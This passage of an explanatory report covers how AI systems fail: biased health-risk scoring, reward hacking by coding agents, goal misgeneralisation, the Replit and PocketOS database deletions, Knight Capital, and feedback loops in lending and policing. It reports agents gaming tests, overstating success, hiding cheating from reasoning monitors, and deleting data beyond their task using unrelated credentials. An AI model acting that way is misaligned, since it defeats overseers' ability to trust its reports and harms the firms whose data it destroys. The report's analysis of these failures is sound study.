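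The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to lower trust in doctors and unequal treatment by them. Predicting cost more accurately would not have closed the gap in health, because actual costs were lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients.

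Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. They changed only what each one predicted, and compared the patients that each placed in the top 3 per cent.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
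| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The paper's most often quoted figure, a larger rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until those at the margin were equally ill. None of the retrained algorithms came close to that increase.

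The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the original bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same groups.

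This is only partly a case of Goodhart's law. Cost was already a biased measure of need before anyone used it as a target, and patients were not raising their costs to get into the programme. But relying on the score did make the gap in the records affect who got help. Goodhart's law applies more directly when a system searches for ways to raise the measure.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is easy to see in a game. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score very well without finishing the race, by driving in circles and hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared.

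The measure can also be another model. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes how OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. In training, the model that graded ChatGPT's answers gave higher scores to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT began mentioning them more often. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the pattern. It did little harm, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen it.

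With coding agents, the measure is often a set of automated tests, since the agents write more code than people can read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. In a database project, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test needed both in one query. The written instructions required everything the hidden tests checked.

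Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the worst gap was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run).

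The gap includes honest failures as well as clear hacks such as a table of memorised answers. An agent that tried to build a working database but couldn't make its parts work together would also pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. The benchmark is better evidence that passing visible tests means little on large projects than that agents usually cheat.

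Other evaluators look at what the agent did, rather than at a gap in scores. Rogero collects several of their results:

- In early 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a coding test.
- In June 2026, the coding-software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a standard benchmark. In 63 per cent of the successful runs, the auditor judged that the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.
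- In August 2026, the research group Transluce studied transcripts of real coding sessions with users. It found that agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, and rated the behaviour as severe in nearly 2 per cent of sessions.

These rates are not comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ. Test designers often choose tasks that are hard to do honestly, so the high rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The 2 per cent figure is probably closer to what users see, though it counts only severe cases.

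Reward hacking can be common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026), the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR trusts none of its estimates, which were 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) with the cheating attempts left out.

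It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers tests of hacking skill with rules on what the models could attack. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules, with no clear trend by capability. The institute thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Rogero cites two studies in which stronger models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception. In the work by Zhao and colleagues, stronger models generally cheated less.

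Telling an agent not to cheat has had little effect in some tests. In an experiment that METR published in June 2025, the agent reward hacked in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, and also in 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat". When METR asked it to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 per cent. The differences between wordings may be due to chance, but none came close to stopping the reward hacking.

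### The right objective and the wrong goal

The failure in CoastRunners could be traced to the scoring formula, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. Uuk and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from reward hacking.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was the right objective, but in training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, just as the two lending rules had the same accuracy.

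Goal misgeneralisation can therefore result from underspecified training in a system that acts on a goal. The simplest way to tell it from reward hacking is to score the new behaviour with the original objective. The circling boat still scores high, so its designers need a different objective, whereas the agent that ignores the coin scores low and needs different training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often.

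Writers don't always distinguish between these two kinds of failure. Rogero classes a pneumonia detector as a case of reward hacking. The detector learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the diagnoses it learned from were correct, its objective was sound and it failed in new conditions, so it is more like the CoinRun agent or the model that relied on ink marks.

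### What designers gain by leaving the method open

Designers accept these risks because they often don't know a good method. The kidney model in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues came from a project that used the records of 703,782 patients. The original system predicted 55.8 per cent of all episodes of acute kidney injury, and 90.2 per cent of those that led to dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead. A doctor could write down some of the warning signs, but probably not how thousands of measurements combine over time. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that "we can't manage millions of health care variables using humans alone".

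Leaving the method to the system also saves designers work and can lead to better solutions. The search that finds a shortcut to a high score in a computer game can also find a faster algorithm, so designers who ruled out every unexpected method would rule out the faster algorithm too.

But designers don't have to leave every choice to the system. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's data, and the model predicted just as well on the ordinary test. The designers had nothing to gain from letting it use the hospital's timetable. In general, if many models are equally accurate, designers should be able to choose one with a desirable property and lose little or no accuracy.

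### Is it just bad engineering?

A sceptic could say that these are all ordinary mistakes that careful designers would have avoided, and would be largely right. Changing the target removed most of the measured bias in the health software. Moving some coins helped the CoinRun agent, and a scoring formula that rewarded progress around the course would have stopped the boat from circling.

Finding a less biased target can also take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for finding biased targets on the health-cost problem. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data, was enough to show which target was least biased. Obermeyer asked manufacturers for a "basic set of audits" before their products reach patients, which seems a modest request. As the table above shows, the health software predicted cost less well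 when it predicted need better, but a hospital that wants to help sick people should accept that.

The sceptic's case is weaker for failures nobody has noticed yet. The health audit worked because the researchers suspected a racial gap, had separate data on health, and could see what the software predicted. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the cost predictions, however carefully, would have found almost nothing wrong.

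Stress tests can find many of these problems, but somebody has to design them for each use. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another. Passing a test with pixelated photographs, for example, doesn't show that a model can handle low contrast. The tests also apply to one trained model at a time, so a company has to run them again whenever it retrains its model. D'Amour and colleagues expect that some aspect of any very complex model will remain underspecified, and they advise designers to make sure it isn't one that matters for the intended use.

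Reward hacking is harder to remove by testing, because the system can learn to beat the tests too. Zhao and colleagues could detect the gap because the agents never saw the hidden tests. A developer who trained agents on those tests would need new hidden ones. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the gap grew.

Developers can also close loopholes, and Rogero reports wide agreement that this reduces reward hacking. But when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked commands its agents were using to find answers online, the agents tried other commands. Reading an agent's written reasoning also catches some cheating. But if developers then penalise the cheating they find this way, training can produce agents that still cheat but no longer write about it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that asking them afterwards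 whether they had cheated was also unreliable. Its staff review the records of its published capability tests by hand, which takes time that ordinary customers may not have.

So the objection is strongest for a fixed system with a narrow job, such as scoring patients, and weakest for an agent that can look for new ways to pass its tests. The imaginary bank is in between. It could find out whether job changers are a bad risk by lending to 200 of them with clean records. About six would default if the missed-payment rule is right, and about 120 if a new job is as bad a sign as it was in the old town. That is a cheap experiment for a bank that already suspects the problem. But if the model uses 30 facts about each applicant, there are 435 pairs of facts whose effects could be hard to separate in the same way, and testing each pair with 200 loans would take 87,000 loans.

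## What happens when a system acts with no person in between?

A lending rule that refuses the wrong people does no harm until a person or program acts on it. A loan officer who reads each score first may notice a few puzzling recommendations and complain to the supplier. If the software sends out the refusals itself, thousands of people may get one before anybody at the bank looks.

### From advice to action without review

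Chan and colleagues list directness of impact as one of four characteristics of agency. It ranges from giving advice to taking action that nobody reviews. In April 2026, Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, offered options across most of this range. Abdelwahab describes them in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. One option is Railway's API, which lets other programs send commands to Railway.

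| Level | What a person has to do | At the imaginary bank | At Railway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Make the decision | An officer reads the score and decides | An assistant diagnoses a failed launch |
| Default | Confirm the system's choice or change it | The form arrives with "refuse" already ticked | Proposed changes wait in a list until a person edits and launches them |
| Veto | Notice the action and stop it in time | Refusals go out after two days unless an officer objects | The dashboard deletes data after 48 hours unless the customer cancels |
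| No review | Nothing | The software refuses applicants at once | The API deleted data at once |

The levels differ most when nobody is paying attention. If an officer ignores the system's advice, nothing happens, but if the officer has only a veto and doesn't use it, the refusal goes out. A veto therefore stops an error only if somebody is watching and recognises it, which reviewers don't always do.

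The levels describe individual actions rather than whole systems. A Railway customer who deleted a database by clicking a button had two days to reconsider, but the same command sent by a program through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab notes that AI agents tend to use the API, so their deletions were more likely to happen without a delay.

### Speed, volume and time

For a system that keeps making the same mistake, a simple formula gives a rough idea of the damage:

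harm = r × p × T × c

Here r is the number of actions per day, p is the share that go wrong, T is the number of days until somebody stops the system, and c is the irreversible harm from each wrong action.

Suppose a fault makes 2 per cent of the bank's decisions wrong, and the bank takes 30 days to find and fix it. A loan officer who decides 20 cases a day makes 12 wrong decisions in that time. Software that decides 5,000 cases a day makes 3,000. The error rate is the same, but the bank would have to stop the software within about three hours to keep its total to 12.

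Stopping a system quickly doesn't help if its first mistake is disastrous. If a program deletes the only copy of a database, switching it off a second later doesn't bring the data back. The company running the program needs a check before the deletion or a way to undo it.

### Knight Capital

Ordinary software can also do great damage before anyone stops it. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

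Knight used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop trading when it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

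On 1 August the eighth server therefore kept trading after it had filled customers' orders. The router made 4 million trades from 212 orders, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight had chances to notice the problem earlier. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read messages of that type. After it opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

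The limit was $2 million, and Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, too fast for any person to react. An automatic cut-off could have reacted in time, but Knight had not linked the limit to one.

Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. AI agents can also compound an error. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it.

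Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

Machine learning adds two difficulties to a case like Knight's. An engineer could find and repair the causes of Knight's loss in the code, such as the missing counter, but no programmer wrote the rule by which a trained model chooses an action. Knight's router could also only send orders, while an agent built on a language model can combine whatever commands, files and passwords it can reach, so its operator can't list in advance all the ways it might go wrong.

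### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people describe the software they want in plain language and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app for SaaStr's members. He later declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission.

The agent had access to SaaStr's live data throughout. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and real use. SaaStr admits it was at fault for never imagining this. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

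After nine days of work, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore them because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Heise online reports that he still lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he spent building the app before the deletion.

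SaaStr describes the agent's statements as lying and attempted concealment, but the false claim about the rollback has a simpler explanation. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack points out that Replit's documentation, which a user could have checked, said that a rollback covered database changes.

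Missing documentation doesn't explain everything. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) recounts that Lemkin also complained of fake reports and a database of 4,000 invented people. The accounts differ on what his well-known eleven warnings were about. SaaStr says he gave them in capital letters about the freeze, while in The Register's report they seem to be about the invented data.

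When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had panicked when a query came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). That message is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model produces such explanations the same way it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Masad confirmed the deletion itself. On 20 July he called it "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

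Lemkin told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" even if he had known more about AI's tendency to "lie". But he said he would have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long account that the founder, Jer Crane, published about 30 hours later.

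The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found that a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to. It searched for a token (a kind of password for programs) and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send the deletion command to the API, which required no confirmation. The volume contained the live database, and the backups disappeared from view along with it.

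On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. Readers who saw only his post would have thought three months of records were probably gone.

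When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also quoted an instruction against destructive commands and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this explanation as a confession. It is at least consistent with what happened, and he confirms that the quoted rules resembled Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules.

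Crane mainly blamed the two suppliers. He argued that Cursor advertised safeguards that didn't work, and that Railway accepted an irreversible command without confirmation, stored backups with the data they protected, and issued tokens with unlimited power. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility for its model. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

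Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says customers could already create a token limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". On backups, Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the command only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway kept separate disaster backups off site.

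Railway then gave the API the same 48-hour delay as its dashboard. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools. This limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" with this connection goes too far.

### The agent's choice and the access people gave it

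Both agents made a bad choice that people had already made possible. The agent's choice and what people had done to make it possible were separate causes, because changing either could have prevented the loss. If the PocketOS agent had asked about the credential, the overly powerful token would have stayed unused in its file. If the token had covered only web domains, the agent's attempt to delete the volume would have failed with an error message.

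A person can make the same mistake with the same access. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer described deleting the wrong volume, which held live data, through the same API command on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

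So the API was dangerous whoever used it. But the customer on the forum was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and picked the wrong one. The PocketOS agent's task didn't involve deleting anything, yet it searched for a way to do so. An operator who gives an agent even a small job may therefore expose the company to every risk the agent's access allows.

An agent's access is usually easier to control than its choices. Both operators had given their agents written rules, and the agents broke them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only "advisory" and that suppliers should enforce limits in the tokens and the API. Such limits work even when the agent chooses badly, although they may also stop it from doing something useful.

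### Where control failed

Safety engineers can study accidents that have several causes with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an organisation and its technology as a set of control loops. A loss becomes possible when the loops fail to keep the whole system within its safety constraints, even if every component does what its designers intended. Engineers also use this model in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards, usually before anything has gone wrong.

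Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt the method to systems that contain AI. It has four steps, which can also be applied to PocketOS after the event:

1. Identify the losses and the hazards, meaning the states that can lead to those losses. PocketOS's loss was its clients' records. The hazard was that one unconfirmed command could remove the live data and every backup the company could see.
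2. Model the control structure: who directs what, and what information comes back.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe. The deletion command was harmless for an empty test volume and disastrous for this one.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, by checking each part of the loop.

The fourth step locates failures in every part of the loop between the agent and the database.

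| Part of the loop | At PocketOS | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller, which selects the action | The agent | It selected deletion as a repair for a mismatched credential |
| Process model, the controller's picture of what it controls | The agent's assumption about the volume | It treated the volume as part of staging only |
| Actuator, which carries out the action | The token and the API | The token covered the whole account, and the API deleted the volume at once |
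| Controlled process | The volume | One command affected both the live data and the backups |
| Sensor, which reports the result | Railway's responses and dashboard | No warning came first, and afterwards the backups looked lost |

Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both a controller and something that people control. The PocketOS agent controlled the volume, and the company's staff were supposed to control the agent. The staff's process model was also wrong, because they thought the token could only manage domains. They also had no practical way to intervene within nine seconds.

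The analysis is more useful than asking whether "the AI" or "the humans" caused the deletion, because it identifies several places where somebody could have prevented it. It doesn't show which failure mattered most or who deserves the blame. Such a table is also easier to fill in after an accident than before one. Barrett and colleagues developed their framework for a simple control loop and left systems with several agents, or with people and AI sharing the controller's role, to later work. The PocketOS case involved an agent, its operator and two suppliers, which makes it more complicated than a simple control loop.

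### How common are such events?

Public databases show that agent failures happen, but not how often. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, and its *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152. If the database numbers its entries in order, it gained only about 300 incidents of all kinds in the nine months between them. Both cases became public because a founder posted about them, and a company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to report the loss.

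The details can be wrong as well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. It also lists the outage as 30 hours long, a figure that may come from how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post.

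Another approach is to collect conversations that users have shared online. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. Its collection is larger, but it includes deceptive or manipulative behaviour as well as damage, and it depends on what users notice and choose to post. Bollinger and colleagues note that much of the best evidence, such as records of commands sent through APIs, belongs to companies and isn't public.

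Surveys avoid the need for a public report by asking firms directly, and they give much higher figures:

- EMA, a technology research firm, found that 65 per cent of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.
- A Harris Poll for Dataiku surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries about agents that broke company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) gives the result as 31 per cent worldwide and 53 per cent in the UK.
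- ServiceNow reported that 88 per cent of UK firms had had an "agentic security incident" in the past year, according to Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*.
- Gravitee reported that half of firms had had security incidents involving AI agents, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Dataiku, ServiceNow and Gravitee all sell products for managing AI agents, so they benefit if customers worry about agents. This gives them a reason to prefer a broad definition of an incident, though it doesn't make their figures false. The definitions matter, since the two UK figures, published within a month of each other, differ by 35 percentage points. An agent that opens a file it shouldn't has acted out of scope, and may have caused a security incident, without affecting any customer.

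The UK's high figure in the Harris Poll is also hard to interpret. It could mean that British organisations have a particular problem with governance, as The News International suggests, or that they use more agents, keep better records or are more willing to admit to failures. If the eight countries had equal shares of the sample, about 86 of the officers were British, which would give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The gap between the UK and worldwide figures is larger than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

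Even an honest survey with a precise question would not give a failure rate for agents, because it counts firms with at least one incident. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. The share of firms with at least one incident is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of agents per firm. That share rises from about 50 per cent with 70 agents per firm to about 88 per cent with 210, although the agents are equally reliable.

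Calculating an error rate requires a count of mistakes, a count of opportunities to make them, and a fixed definition of a mistake. That definition must specify whether failures in laboratory tests count, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which TechTarget also covers. Anthropic's study of nearly a million agent actions covered enough actions for a rate, but its figure of 0.8 per cent was for actions that looked irreversible, and most of those may have been what the user wanted.

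Hosting companies could produce a better figure for at least one kind of damage. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, so it could calculate the share of deletions that its customers cancel. It would still have to identify which commands came from agents, because in April its API treated them like commands from any other program.

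## How do harms build up indirectly?

Harm that builds up from thousands of decisions that each look reasonable is hard to measure by counting incidents. Counting works for deleted databases because each deletion happens at a particular moment and somebody notices. Chan and colleagues call a harm delayed if its cause has no immediate effect, and systemic if it is "pervasively embedded in society". They warn that even systems that make only low-stakes decisions can cause both kinds of harm.

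Indirect harm often builds up through a feedback loop. People and institutions react to a system's outputs, their reactions become data, and designers train the next version on that data.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Suppose the imaginary bank charges riskier borrowers more interest. In one group, 6 per cent would default even at the lowest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to make another 0.25 per cent of the group default. If the bank predicts 6 per cent, 7.5 per cent default. After retraining, the model predicts 7.5 per cent, and 7.875 per cent default. As the bank keeps retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 8 per cent.

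Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a similar lending example. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, z for one person's data and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on that person. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the model with parameters θ. The model's average error in use is then

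PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

This is hard to minimize because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. What companies usually do is retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is at a stable point if this procedure returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

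ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how strongly the world reacts to the model. When the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The error function must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, which gives it a single minimum, and its slope must change at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the parameters' distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

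In the bank example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Since ε is 0.25, each round removes three-quarters of the remaining gap. If ε were 1.2, the predictions would rise from 6 per cent to 13.2 and then 21.8, and keep climbing.

Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate forever. Imagine a traffic app that predicts a jam on a bridge, so drivers avoid it and the bridge stays clear. The app's next version learns that the bridge is clear and sends everyone there. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers a way around this problem, which is to look for a stable mixture of models and have the company choose among them at random. The method doesn't require the data to respond smoothly to changes in the model.

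But a stable model can still cause harm. At the bank's stable point, the model predicts that 80 of 1,000 borrowers will default, and 80 do, so it would pass an accuracy test. Yet 20 of those 80 default only because of the interest the bank charged. Retraining made the model more accurate by adjusting its predictions to include these extra defaults.

The bank could discover this by charging some randomly chosen borrowers the lowest rate and comparing defaults. Defaults can take months or years to appear, so they are an example of what Chin and colleagues call a lagging indicator. Borrowers couldn't discover it from their own loans.

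### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send more patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the records come from those patrols.

Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime, and a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on each visit to either one. Each day, software sends one patrol to a district chosen at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. Each district starts with one recorded crime.

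Say the first new record comes from A. A now has two records to B's one, so it gets two-thirds of the patrols. If the next record also comes from A, its share rises to three-quarters. There is still just as much crime in B, but the police are there less often to find it.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After 100 new records, the number from district A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the district had been chosen each day by a fair coin toss, the number would almost certainly be near 50. The patrol shares eventually settle, but at a random level, and half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. Starting with more data makes extreme results less likely but doesn't correct an initial imbalance. If A starts with six records and B with four, A's expected long-run share is 60 per cent. So the software can preserve the effects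 of past bias even if every officer now records crime honestly.

Ensign and colleagues also prove that if crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, it should get about 52 per cent of them, in proportion to its crime. But the shift can take a very long time. Starting with one record each and ignoring chance, the district with more crime would have about a million records before the other's share of patrols fell to 22 per cent. With a gap that small, early luck affects where patrols go much more than the difference in crime rates does.

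The process was faster in a simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, where the gap was larger and old records gradually dropped out. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with more crime, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the two areas' total.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a crime when no patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols. Ensign and colleagues stress that this share is still wrong, though it is only three percentage points too high. The result assumes that residents report crime equally reliably everywhere.

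One proposal is to discard a share of each area's records of discovered crimes equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose area A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and area B gets 100, so police find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then ignores 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where police tested forecasting software in three divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers got a map with 20 small target areas, without knowing whether software or a human analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when the software chose the areas and days when an analyst did. Arrests roughly doubled inside the software's target areas, but those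 areas also had more crime.

This is good evidence against an immediate effect on who gets arrested, but weak evidence about feedback, because the software used reported burglaries and car crime, not arrests. The two kinds of day also alternated at random and used the same crime history, so a slow drift in the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if police use arrests as the input. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that arrests are only one of many sources in current systems.

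The benefits are also in doubt. The 2015 study of the Los Angeles trial reported that the software reduced crime, but according to R Street's *What Works in American Policing*, several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software. A randomized trial by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

A fair comparison also has to consider what police would do without the software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol's method and hot-spot mapping, an older technique that maps where crime has been concentrated. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's method had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight scenarios and the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. Semsar and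 colleagues warn that its bias grew faster, although on one measure the bias of a hot-spot map based on the last month's crimes usually grew even faster. In some scenarios, the feedback loop sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods. Feedback therefore amplifies an imbalance, but which neighbourhoods it affects depends on the local data.

A police department has patrol logs and crime records, so it could check for a feedback loop within months by comparing the crimes officers discover with those residents report. It could also run a simulation before using the tool. Semsar and colleagues say that Baltimore's police, who began using such tools around 2018, did not evaluate the likely long-term effects beforehand. Residents might notice more patrols on their own street, but not the unrecorded crime elsewhere.

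### Users who become easier to predict

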